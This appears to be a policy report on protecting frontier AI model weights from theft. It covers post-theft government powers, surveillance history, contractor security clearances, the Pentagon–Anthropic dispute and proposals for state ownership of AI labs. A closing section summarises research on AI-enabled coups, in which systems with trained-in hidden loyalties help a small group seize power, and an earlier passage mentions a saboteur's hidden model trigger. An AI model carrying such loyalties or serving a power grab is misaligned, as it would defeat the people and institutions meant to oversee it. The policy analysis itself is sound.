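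Ayres thought the case for "literally turning the country upside down" to find stolen plutonium would be overwhelming. Officials would have almost no time to search for stolen model weights, because a thief could copy a ten-terabyte model to another machine in about 13 minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. After that, finding the first copy would only help show who took it.

Scanning cloud storage for the stolen weights would catch only careless thieves, though officials might still want cloud companies to do it. Software could compare each file's digital fingerprint with that of the weights, without anyone reading customers' other files. But encrypting the weights changes their fingerprint, and any competent spy would encrypt them. The scan would also cover the files of millions of innocent customers. If someone published the weights instead, thousands of people might download them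 within hours, and searching houses for copies would be intrusive and futile.

The case for watching outsiders before a theft is weaker too. Almost anyone might have wanted plutonium for blackmail, so Ayres feared that everyone would become a suspect. A frontier model is most valuable to an organisation with thousands of chips, and RAND's highest security levels are meant to stop attackers who work for states. Investigators therefore have most reason to watch foreign intelligence officers and the employees they approach. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 already lets a special court authorise wiretaps on foreign agents in the United States.

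### What a government could still do

A government that lost a model would have several responses left, and the United States has used all of them for other purposes.

| Response | Main legal power | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Deny chips | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | From 2020, cut the Chinese company Huawei off from many foreign-made chips |
| Take down servers | Seizure warrants, and help from foreign police | In 2024, police from ten countries took down 34 servers of the LockBit ransomware gang |
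| Delete files remotely | Rule 41 of the federal criminal procedure rules, widened in 2016 | By January 2025, the FBI had deleted Chinese spyware from about 4,200 American computers |
| Sabotage the rival's project | A presidential finding reported to Congress, or military cyber authority | The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges |
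| Harden likely targets | Emergency directives to civilian federal agencies | In 2021, ordered agencies to repair the Log4j software flaw |

A chip ban imposed after a theft would come too late to stop a state from running the stolen model, but it could still stop the state from running it for millions of users. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 agents running on the model might need about 5,800 chips at realistic efficiency. That is about 4 percent of the 140,000 chips that CNAS estimated smugglers took into China in 2024 alone.

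Takedowns and remote deletion work best in the first hours. Thieves often move data through rented machines in other countries, and a warrant could let the FBI seize or wipe a copy on an American server before it moves on. Rule 41 lets a judge authorise a remote search even when the thief has hidden the computer's location, but it doesn't bind a foreign government or help once the file is on a disconnected machine in Beijing. The ransomware group LockBit was back online within days of police seizing its servers.

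The same power extends to innocent people's computers. In 2021 the FBI removed hackers' tools from hundreds of American mail servers without asking the owners first. A judge had approved a warrant that limited what agents could touch. A warrant for stolen weights could be just as narrow, since agents would be looking for one file. Courts could also exclude any evidence of unrelated crimes that officers came across, as Barton proposed for plutonium searches.

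Sabotage could do more lasting damage than deleting files, because a wrecked data centre takes longer to replace. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage would deter states from racing for dominance in AI. But the United States would have to know where the model was running, and the target could retaliate against American data centres. Malware can also spread beyond its target, as Stuxnet did when it infected many computers outside Iran. At home, sabotage restricts few people's liberty, but the public learns little about it. For a covert action, the president must sign a finding and notify Congress's intelligence committees. Since 2018, the law has treated many secret military cyber operations as ordinary military activity, so they don't require a finding.

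Hardening targets is the most useful response against a model stolen for hacking, because it works however many copies exist. The developer still has the model and can use it to find the flaws the thief will find. It could then tell the software makers, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos to selected organisations for defensive work. Little effort is wasted if the theft turns out to be a false alarm, because the repairs will be needed anyway when rivals catch up. But this response depends on the company admitting the theft quickly, which California's reporting law doesn't require unless someone has been hurt.

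None of these responses needs curfews, house searches or files on protesters. If officials asked for such powers after a theft of weights, they would have to explain what the powers were for.

### An emergency power that lasted 14 years

After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records held the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. From 2006 the surveillance court approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that nearly all call records were relevant because some might later prove useful.

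The public learned of the programme in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Officials defended it by saying that surveillance had helped to disrupt dozens of plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, examined the classified evidence and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack. Three of the board's five members also thought the programme was illegal.

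Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015, and phone companies kept the records from then on. The NSA could request the records of a suspect's contacts and of their contacts. In 2018, because of technical errors, it deleted everything it had received this way, and it soon stopped using the system. The board reported in 2020 that the system had cost $100 million and had twice produced information the FBI didn't already have. The NSA's authority to request the records lapsed that March.

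Defenders of the original programme had a reasonable argument in 2001, when nobody knew whether more attacks were coming. By 2006 they could have tested that argument against the programme's results, but most of the people who saw those results were running the programme.

### Which limits worked

Section 215 had expiry dates from the start, but Congress renewed it in 2010 and 2011, when the public knew nothing about the bulk collection. The deadlines began to matter after the leak, when legislators had to defend a renewal in public. Section 702, which lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications from American companies, came under similar pressure in June 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Pulte appointment threatens fragile spy powers deal* that Senate Democrats warned that President Trump's choice to lead the intelligence agencies could make an extension harder to pass. A deadline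 lets legislators consider who will hold a power as well as what it is for.

An expiry date is a much weaker limit on a power if the official who holds the power can extend it. A national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was renewed again in 2025.

Court approval did little to limit surveillance while judges heard only the government's side. The surveillance court refused 11 of about 33,900 applications up to 2012. Its presiding judge said it had required substantial changes to about a quarter of the applications it received in one three-month period, so the number of refusals understates its influence. But the court approved the phone programme roughly every 90 days from 2006, and it was 2013 before it issued an opinion explaining why the programme was lawful. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court heard lawyers for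 both sides and ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the collection.

Inspectors general, the auditors inside government departments, have done better when Congress has ordered them to investigate. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had sent phone companies more than 700 letters claiming an emergency, often when there was none. The FBI stopped using the letters. But presidents can remove inspectors general who embarrass them, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 without giving Congress the notice the law requires.

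Published counts are harder to get rid of quietly. The intelligence agencies' own figures showed that the NSA collected 434 million call records from only 11 targets in 2018, so anyone could see that a programme aimed at a few suspects still covered a vast number of calls. The figures couldn't show whether the records were useful, and the board had to read secret files to find out.

The board can no longer reliably do this. Trump removed its Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one member, two short of a quorum. Two of them sued, and James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging judges to side with them in November 2026. If they lose, a president could dismiss any member who criticised an emergency programme.

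An emergency power to respond to stolen model weights would need a much shorter term than the Patriot Act's. If rivals usually match a model within about six months, Congress could set the power to expire after six months and, before voting on any extension, publish how often officials had used it.

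## Private laboratories under government security rules

The United States can set security rules for laboratories before a theft occurs. It has long had such rules for cleared contractors, the private firms it trusts with classified information. About 10,000 of these firms have some 12,500 sites, and they employ most of the 984,000 contractor staff whom the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) vets continuously.

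### How a firm gets a clearance

A company can apply for a security clearance only if a government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors it and shows that the company needs classified information for a particular contract. The company must be organised under American law and sign an agreement to follow the government's security rules. It must also appoint a facility security officer to run its security system and a senior official to watch for insider threats. Both of them, and the company's top manager, must be American citizens with their own clearances.

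The company also has to list its foreign ties, including any foreign investor with 5 percent or more of a class of its shares. A company with a foreign stake can still qualify, but DCSA requires more protection as the investor's influence grows. If the investor has a small holding and no seat on the board, the board can pass a resolution to keep them away from classified work. If a foreign parent owns the whole company, government-approved American directors must keep the parent away from classified information. BAE Systems, the British arms maker, runs its large American subsidiary this way.

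DCSA inspects cleared sites and rates them on a five-step scale from superior to unsatisfactory. Between inspections, the company must report lost documents, suspicious approaches to its staff and changes in its ownership. If it doesn't fix a serious weakness, DCSA can suspend its right to new classified work or revoke its clearance. A firm with plenty of other customers could survive these penalties more easily than one that depends on defence contracts.

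### Secret and public work in one company

Many large contractors also do ordinary business, which is possible because secrecy covers only part of their work. Boeing builds the P-8, a submarine hunter for the US Navy, on the body of its 737 airliner. It assembles the aircraft in Renton, near Seattle, where it also builds passenger 737s, and installs the military equipment at a separate site. An airline can inspect the jet it is buying without going near the Navy's sensors, and most Boeing staff don't need to know how those sensors work.

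This arrangement fails if sensitive material is left outside the most protected systems. In early 2018, Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of material on undersea warfare from a Navy contractor, the Washington Post reported. The material was highly sensitive, but the contractor kept it on its unclassified network.

It also fails if someone inside the boundary can take too much. Edward Snowden had a clearance and worked at an NSA site in Hawaii, first for the computer company Dell and then for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. He had been with Booz Allen for less than three months when he flew to Hong Kong in May 2013 with a huge number of secret files. Another contractor, USIS, had carried out his most recent background investigation. The Justice Department later accused USIS of passing on at least 665,000 investigations without a proper review, and in 2015 the firm settled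 by agreeing to forgo at least $30 million in payments.

Better vetting might not have stopped Snowden, who objected to secret surveillance and wasn't working for a foreign service when he was hired. The files were on the NSA's own network, so Booz Allen had little chance of noticing that he was copying them. The NSA responded with a two-person rule for system administrators, the kind of control the SL5 standard uses for model weights. Booz Allen kept its government work. In 2016 the FBI arrested another of its employees at the NSA, Harold Martin, who had been taking secret files home for about 20 years.

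### When the secret is also the product

Boeing can keep its secret equipment away from its airline customers because they don't need it, but an AI laboratory makes money by letting the public use the model whose weights it most needs to protect. Even if the weights stay in a secure enclave, customers can still distil the model by training another one on its outputs.

Ordinary classification also doesn't cover a company's own technology, so a laboratory with a clearance would have to guard the government's classified data but not the weights of its commercial model. It could pass an inspection of its secure room even if the server holding those weights were badly protected. The government could pay for a military version and classify that, but a thief could still steal the commercial model it was based on.

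The government also has less influence over AI companies than over arms makers. CNAS (2024) noted that the government is the defence industry's ultimate client, whereas private companies make most of the decisions in frontier AI. In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, about 1.5 percent of the company's roughly $13 billion in revenue that year. Foreign ownership would be another complication. SoftBank, a Japanese company, owned about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, more than twice the level at which a cleared contractor has to declare a foreign shareholder.

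Security clearances would be useful for a few people at a laboratory, such as the head of security and the staff who protect the model weights, who could then receive classified warnings about foreign spies. The Department of Homeland Security already sponsors clearances for some managers at power companies and banks for this purpose, without making their employers defence contractors.

### AI models on classified networks

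The government already uses commercial models for secret work. In 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection for intelligence agencies. The next year OpenAI and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory installed the weights of a reasoning model on the supercomputer Venado, which the laboratory then moved to a classified network. The Pentagon runs frontier models on classified systems and on GenAI.mil, an unclassified service, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

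These networks keep government secrets with the government, while the laboratory's other business remains unclassified. But each installation creates another copy of the weights, which the laboratory must trust someone else's staff to guard. The copy may well be safer there than at a laboratory near SL3, although Snowden and Martin both took their files from classified networks.

Restrictions also make the models less useful. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce what took four hours on government systems, where staff could not build AI agents or use the model in their inboxes. That is one person's estimate, and GenAI.mil was still new, but a twelvefold difference would be ruinous for a laboratory doing all its research under similar conditions.

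Some cooperation needs no permanent installation. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing body examine their models before release. Specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, also tested Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons in a top-secret setting. In 2025 they gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that they could share without revealing how a warhead works, and the company used it to build a filter that caught about 95 percent of test questions about weapons.

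### What NSPM-11 offers and what it demands

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, sets out terms for companies that work with the military and intelligence agencies. It gives the agencies 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. Agencies may share intelligence about threats with companies, stage mock attacks with them, and help them vet staff and secure data centres. They may also support research that companies can't do alone and provide technical help like that given to defence contractors.

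This help covers much of what a laboratory cannot do for itself. But a company can refuse it, and one that accepts doesn't have to reach any particular level of security.

The memorandum's binding terms are about control. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also cancel contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the policies to become contract requirements.

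The ban on disabling a system has a military justification, since no commander wants a supplier to be able to switch off a weapon during a battle. But it could also hinder security. A company that discovered a saboteur's hidden trigger in its model would want to replace the model at once, and would have to get approval first. Contracts could solve this by setting up a process that gives approval within hours.

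Protection against theft is optional, while the government's control of its purchases is compulsory. This is odd, because the duties would more naturally be reversed if the main aim were to keep weights from foreign states.

Review of the memorandum is limited because companies gain no right to enforce it in court and Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days. The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

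Two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations viewed the directive more favourably in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity with President Biden's policy than change, but doubted that people would trust this White House to respect limits. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, noted that nobody had settled who decides which uses of AI are lawful, and wanted Congress to write the limits into law.

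### The dispute with Anthropic

A dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude had already led to a lawsuit. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, but Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

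Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one supply chain risk designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, but it could not tell military contractors to cut unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

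On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Hegseth had made it under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases, which Congress passed amid alarm about the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and Chinese equipment makers. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk the law covered.

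On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

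A win may come too late to restore the business. By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to Emil Michael, its head of research. Michael told Vincent that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. That is a sound reason to use several suppliers, but the Pentagon can do so without calling one of them a security risk.

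The two sides were arguing about how the military could use Claude, not about the risk of theft. The Pentagon was entitled to reject terms it disliked, and a military that depends on software has reason to worry about a supplier's restrictions. But Hegseth used a security power in what began as a contract negotiation. NSPM-11 now requires the same department to offer laboratories help with vetting and data centres. A laboratory might hesitate to give its staff's personal records, or details of its defences, to a customer that could use a security law against it after the next disagreement.

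### How other industries enforce security rules

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at RAND looked for better models in other dangerous or sensitive industries. They studied seven American systems of security rules, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care firms, and interviewed experts. The people who set up these systems believed the market alone would not produce enough security. The researchers concluded that an effective system needs a capable authority, clear requirements, checks on compliance and real penalties, and that gaps appear when any of these is weak. They also advised matching requirements to each firm's risk and consulting firms beforehand.

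The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages a mock armed attack on each nuclear power plant at least once every three years to test whether the guards can stop an intruder. By contrast, the health department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the department's audits of medical data protection had checked only eight of 180 requirements. A hospital can therefore have serious weaknesses that go unnoticed until hackers find them.

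In July 2023 Congress let the law on protecting chemical plants from terrorists expire, which ended compulsory federal inspections at about 3,200 high-risk sites. Expiry dates are a useful limit on powers to watch or detain people, but this one removed a duty to secure dangerous chemicals. A law requiring laboratories to protect model weights would be better with regular reviews than with an expiry date.

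### Voluntary, contractual or compulsory

Mitch and colleagues compared four ways of applying these lessons to AI. Their ratings are judgements, because nobody has tried the stronger versions on AI laboratories.

| Approach | Who has to follow the rules | Penalty for a company that doesn't | RAND's rating for security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | None | Low | Low |
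| Industry certification | Companies that join | Loss of the certificate | Medium-low | Low |
| Conditions for federal suppliers | Companies that sell to the government | Loss of federal business | Medium | Medium |
| Compulsory standards | Every high-risk developer | Rising fines, then suspension | High | High |

Contract conditions would not cover a laboratory that doesn't want government customers, though its model would be just as useful to a thief. They also let the buyer set the rules. Voluntary cooperation would cover even less. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders in September that companies' voluntary openness would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

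In November, Feldman and colleagues looked to the president to secure the laboratories. A president can quickly offer help or change what the government requires of its suppliers. But without clear authority from Congress, Trump could not impose a general licensing requirement on companies that sell nothing to the government.

Another proposal from that month, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would give government six months to define hazard levels for AI like those it uses for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as they already do at big banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to buildings and models and check whether safeguards against theft and misuse matched each model's risk. They would have no say in content moderation or business decisions.

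Resident examiners would see weaknesses while there was still time to fix them, but they would also be new insiders. If ten examiners worked at each of five laboratories, a foreign service would have 50 more people it could try to recruit, and any who moved between companies could reveal the secrets of several. Examiners don't need to copy the weights to test their protection, so the two-person rule and the enclave's limits should apply to them as well.

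Congress is also considering three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. A White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

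A duty to secure weights is much narrower than a licence to release a model, which could give officials leverage over what the model says and who may use it. To enforce the security duty, officials need to know how well a laboratory guards its servers, but they don't need to approve the model's output or its users.

Compulsory rules can protect a company's liberty, because a statute can provide things that Anthropic had to fight for, such as written standards, notice, a chance to answer and an appeal. Voluntary schemes guarantee none of these, and companies may feel unable to refuse them. The agency that enforces the rules should also not be the one that buys the models for war. The Commerce Department meets that test, but it showed in June that it can shut down a product by confidential letter, so the right of appeal matters more than which department enforces the rules.

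## State ownership of frontier AI

Compulsory security rules would leave the laboratories in private hands, and some people doubt that any private company can defend itself against a leading state. A government can go further by ordering a company to do certain work, taking shares in it, owning a laboratory that a contractor runs, or bringing all frontier development into one state project. Each of these steps gives the government more control than the last, but doesn't always improve security.

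| Form of control | Who owns the weights | What it could add against theft |
|---|---|---|
| Orders under the Defense Production Act | The company | Quicker delivery of protected chips and equipment |
| Equity stake | The company | Nothing, unless the shares carry a veto over security decisions |
| Government-owned laboratory run by a contractor | The state | Power to classify the weights, and no need for customers |
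| Single state project | The state | Fewer copies to guard, all under the same protection |

### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III lets him fund new production through loans, purchases and subsidies. President Biden's reporting rules for AI training relied on another part of the Act, which lets the government collect information.

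During its dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, the Pentagon told the company that it might use the Defense Production Act to run its software without its agreement (Bloomberg Government, *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military*, 2026). Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) explains that the government regularly uses the Act to have its orders filled first, and could certainly demand Claude ahead of other customers. Its powers to force new contracts on a company and to allocate goods are much less tested. Officials used them to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and have rarely used them since.

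By default, the regulations let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. Much therefore depends on whether Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits is the same product on new terms or a product the company has never sold. Rozenshtein thought the Act's broad wording slightly favoured the government here. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would look much more like a demand for a new product, and might also violate the company's freedom of speech. Lawfare reported that the administration apparently dropped the threat within days and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk instead, so no judge had to decide.

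The Act could do more to prevent theft if officials used it on suppliers. A Title I order could make them fill a laboratory's orders for shielded racks and encryption devices before those of other customers, and Title III money could help chip makers develop hardware that resists tampering. But Title III purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall need an act of Congress, and Nevo put the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres at tens of billions.

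The allocation power might also let a president create a state monopoly without buying anything. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that if the government took control of the necessary chips, nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

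Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) criticizes presidents of both parties for turning a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Most of the law's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but eight days later President Trump announced up to $150 million under Title III for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). In April, a House committee had voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would allow Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit would be modest because the president declares national emergencies himself.

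### Shares in the companies

In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Under one plan OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, but Anthropic was not taking part (Tech Times 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own a 50 percent stake in the largest AI companies. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that each leading company give the government 5 percent, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). If OpenAI is worth $850 billion (Stan 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*), a 5 percent stake in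 it would be worth about $42 billion and a 50 percent stake $425 billion.

These plans aim to share wealth, and dividends don't protect model files. Shares would improve security only if they carried special rights. For example, the "golden share" in U.S. Steel that the government obtained in 2025 lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in a laboratory could let officials block a risky foreign investor or a cut in the security budget. A security law could do the same at every laboratory, including those that gave the government no shares. A government that profits from a company's sales also has a reason to be lenient when security measures would slow those sales.

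### A laboratory like Los Alamos

The American government owns Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the scientists work for a contractor. The University of California ran the laboratory from 1943 to 2006, and partnerships that include the university have run it since. The Energy Department sets the laboratory's mission, pays its costs and can replace the contractor. Most of the department's other national laboratories work the same way.

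The main legal gain from state ownership is that ordinary classification would cover a frontier model's weights. Prosecutors could then charge leakers with disclosing classified information instead of having to prove the theft of a trade secret. *Situational Awareness* lists the threat of prison for leaking, intensive vetting and the NSA's expertise among the advantages that companies lack.

State ownership would also help security because a government-funded laboratory doesn't need customers. It could keep its model off the internet and tightly limit how fast data leaves the building. If only officials could query the model, outsiders couldn't distil it by training a copy on its answers. But taxpayers would have to replace billions of dollars in lost income, and the public would lose access to the model.

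Congress could obtain some of the security benefits of state ownership without buying an AI laboratory. It could make leaking the weights of designated models a crime, and a private company can already keep an unreleased model in an enclave. State ownership would make the most difference at a company that refused to use one.

Los Alamos also shows that a state-owned laboratory can manage its secrets badly. In July 2004 its director halted nearly all work there after staff reported two classified disks missing. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed and that someone had made bar codes for them in advance. The government estimated that the stoppage cost as much as $370 million.

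### Two cases for taking over

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the government to end up running the most advanced AI work by about 2027 or 2028. He thinks the companies would join a national effort more or less voluntarily, under contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the government wouldn't have to seize them. A security expert told him that a private crash programme would probably still fail to protect the weights if stealing them were China's top priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the odds of theft below 10 percent. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of one or two years would leave time to make advanced systems safe, but one or two months would not.

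The estimate comes from one unnamed expert in 2024. RAND has since concluded that developers can use proven technology to build SL5 sites for running finished models, which weakens the claim that only the state could do it. Aschenbrenner's case is stronger for algorithmic insights, since the top security level for those would have staff live on site.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Despite the name, the commission wanted long-term contracts for private AI, cloud and data centre companies, with the DPA system's highest priority rating for their supplies. This would speed up the companies' work and give them more funding, but the recommendation does not cover how they would protect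 the AGI they built.

On the left, the journalist Spencer Ackerman wants public ownership for a different reason. His *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He argues that people whose jobs and lives are at stake can't see inside the laboratories, so they can't tell whether the researchers' warnings of extinction are true or a way to raise the share price. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he rejects the French model of the 1980s, in which the state paid large sums to the owners of the firms it took over. He would pay the AI companies' owners nothing and use the Defense Production Act to force the takeover.

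The law is against him on both points. The Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Ackerman also objects that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but a takeover would put that same security state in charge of the models unless Congress designed it very carefully. Still, his argument that the public should control a technology it can't escape doesn't depend on a threat of theft, so better security would not answer it.

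### The spies at Los Alamos

During the Second World War the Army fenced off Los Alamos, censored its residents' mail and investigated its staff. At least four people there gave secrets to the Soviet Union anyway:

- Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945.
- Theodore Hall, a physicist, was 19 when he offered what he knew to Soviet agents on a trip to New York. Prosecutors never charged him.
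- David Greenglass, an army machinist, sketched parts of the bomb's explosive system.
- Oscar Seborer, an army engineer, escaped public notice until historians identified him in 2019.

Army security caught none of the Soviet spies at Los Alamos during the war. American codebreakers found evidence of Klaus Fuchs's spying in Soviet cables in 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

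Fuchs knew so much partly because the laboratory's scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had persuaded the Army to let scientists discuss each other's work, which sped up the project. A state AI project would face the same choice between fast research and limiting what each researcher knows. Screening has improved since 1944, but Snowden and Martin, both cleared contractors, still took files from the NSA.

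A single project would still give thieves fewer targets. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 20 percent chance of losing their weights to a state in a given year. The chance that at least one theft occurs is 67 percent. If one project replaced all five and attracted twice as much effort from thieves as each laboratory had, so that its chance of a theft rose to 40 percent, a theft would still be less likely than with five laboratories.

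But if compulsory rules cut each laboratory's risk to 5 percent, the chance of losing at least one model would fall to 23 percent with all five still competing. The risks also aren't independent, because a flaw in a chip that every laboratory uses would expose them all, so the first calculation overstates the danger of having five targets. A theft from a single project would also be worse, since the thief would find the best ideas of every former laboratory in one place.

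In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought also found the effect on security unclear. A merged project would have less to defend and more help from the government, but it might provoke more serious attacks, and there may be other ways to achieve the same protection. They tentatively concluded that merging would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power.

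### What Congress learned from the atomic monopoly

The United States has tried a state monopoly before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up the Atomic Energy Commission as a civilian body, gave it ownership of all fissile material and the plants that made it, and barred private patents on producing it. Legislators wanted to keep the bomb American as long as they could, and private companies had no atomic business to lose. James Newman, who helped write the law, and Byron Miller later called the field "an island of socialism in the midst of a free enterprise economy", but private contractors such as Du Pont and General Electric did much of the work.

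The monopoly didn't preserve the American lead for long, because the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. The law also offended Britain, which had helped to build the first bombs, by ending the sharing of secrets with it. Britain went on to test its own bomb in 1952.

By 1953 officials and companies wanted to use atomic energy to generate electricity. Britain began building a power station at Calder Hall that year, and in December President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful atomic technology with the world. American legislators worried that a government monopoly would let other countries take the lead in civilian reactors. In 1954 Congress let companies own and run reactors under licence, though the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964.

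The 1954 law required the AEC both to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety. In 1971 a federal appeals court found that the commission's environmental rules made "a mockery" of the National Environmental Policy Act, and the next year some of the commission's own experts publicly doubted that emergency cooling systems would work in an accident. After the 1973 oil crisis, Congress also wanted an agency for all kinds of energy research. In 1974 it abolished the commission and divided its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Research and Development Administration.

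A state AI project that judged the safety of its own models would have the same conflict of interest as the AEC from the start, and it would have no private industry to compare itself with. Taking over AI would also be harder than setting up the AEC. In 1946 the government already owned the whole atomic enterprise, but in 2026 it would have to absorb companies with more than a billion users and many foreign investors and staff.

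Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes any form of nationalisation, whether "hard" (outright ownership) or "soft" (shares or profit-sharing). He argues that competition shows which ideas work, and that under state control officials would decide which firms and technical methods to support. He would address AI's dangers with general regulations or broad taxes.

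The atomic record supports only part of Thierer's objection. The state programme was good at reaching goals it had already set. The Navy's submarine reactors, for example, led to the design that most nuclear power stations now use. A government can also preserve some rivalry inside a monopoly, as the AEC did in 1952 when it opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with Los Alamos. The objection is stronger for civilian uses, which nobody can list in advance, and Congress ended the atomic monopoly to develop them.

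### Who would control the project

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power. Taking over a state has always required the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their work might obey one leader, or have a hidden loyalty trained into them. A group with exclusive access to the best systems could also plan better than everyone else. A single secret project creates exclusive access by design, whereas competition between several laboratories makes it harder to get.

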